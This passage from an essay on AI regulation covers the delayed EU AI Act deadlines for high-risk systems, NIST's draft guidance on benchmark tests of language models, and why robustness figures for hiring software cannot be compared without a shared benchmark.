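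These requirements do not apply yet. In *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, Mills (2026) reports that an amending regulation delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. A second deadline, in August 2028, covers AI in products that already fall under other EU safety laws. The Act is also expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and argues that the amendments mainly bought the EU time.

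In the United States, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on benchmark tests of language models, for comment in 2026.

The EU's rules could create steadier demand for robustness tests than a prize can, because providers will have to report even unflattering results. But the Act does not specify which changes to test. Until there is a shared benchmark, one provider of hiring software could report its accuracy on applications with typing errors, and another its accuracy on applications from a different country. Both figures would describe robustness, but an employer could not use them to compare the two products.
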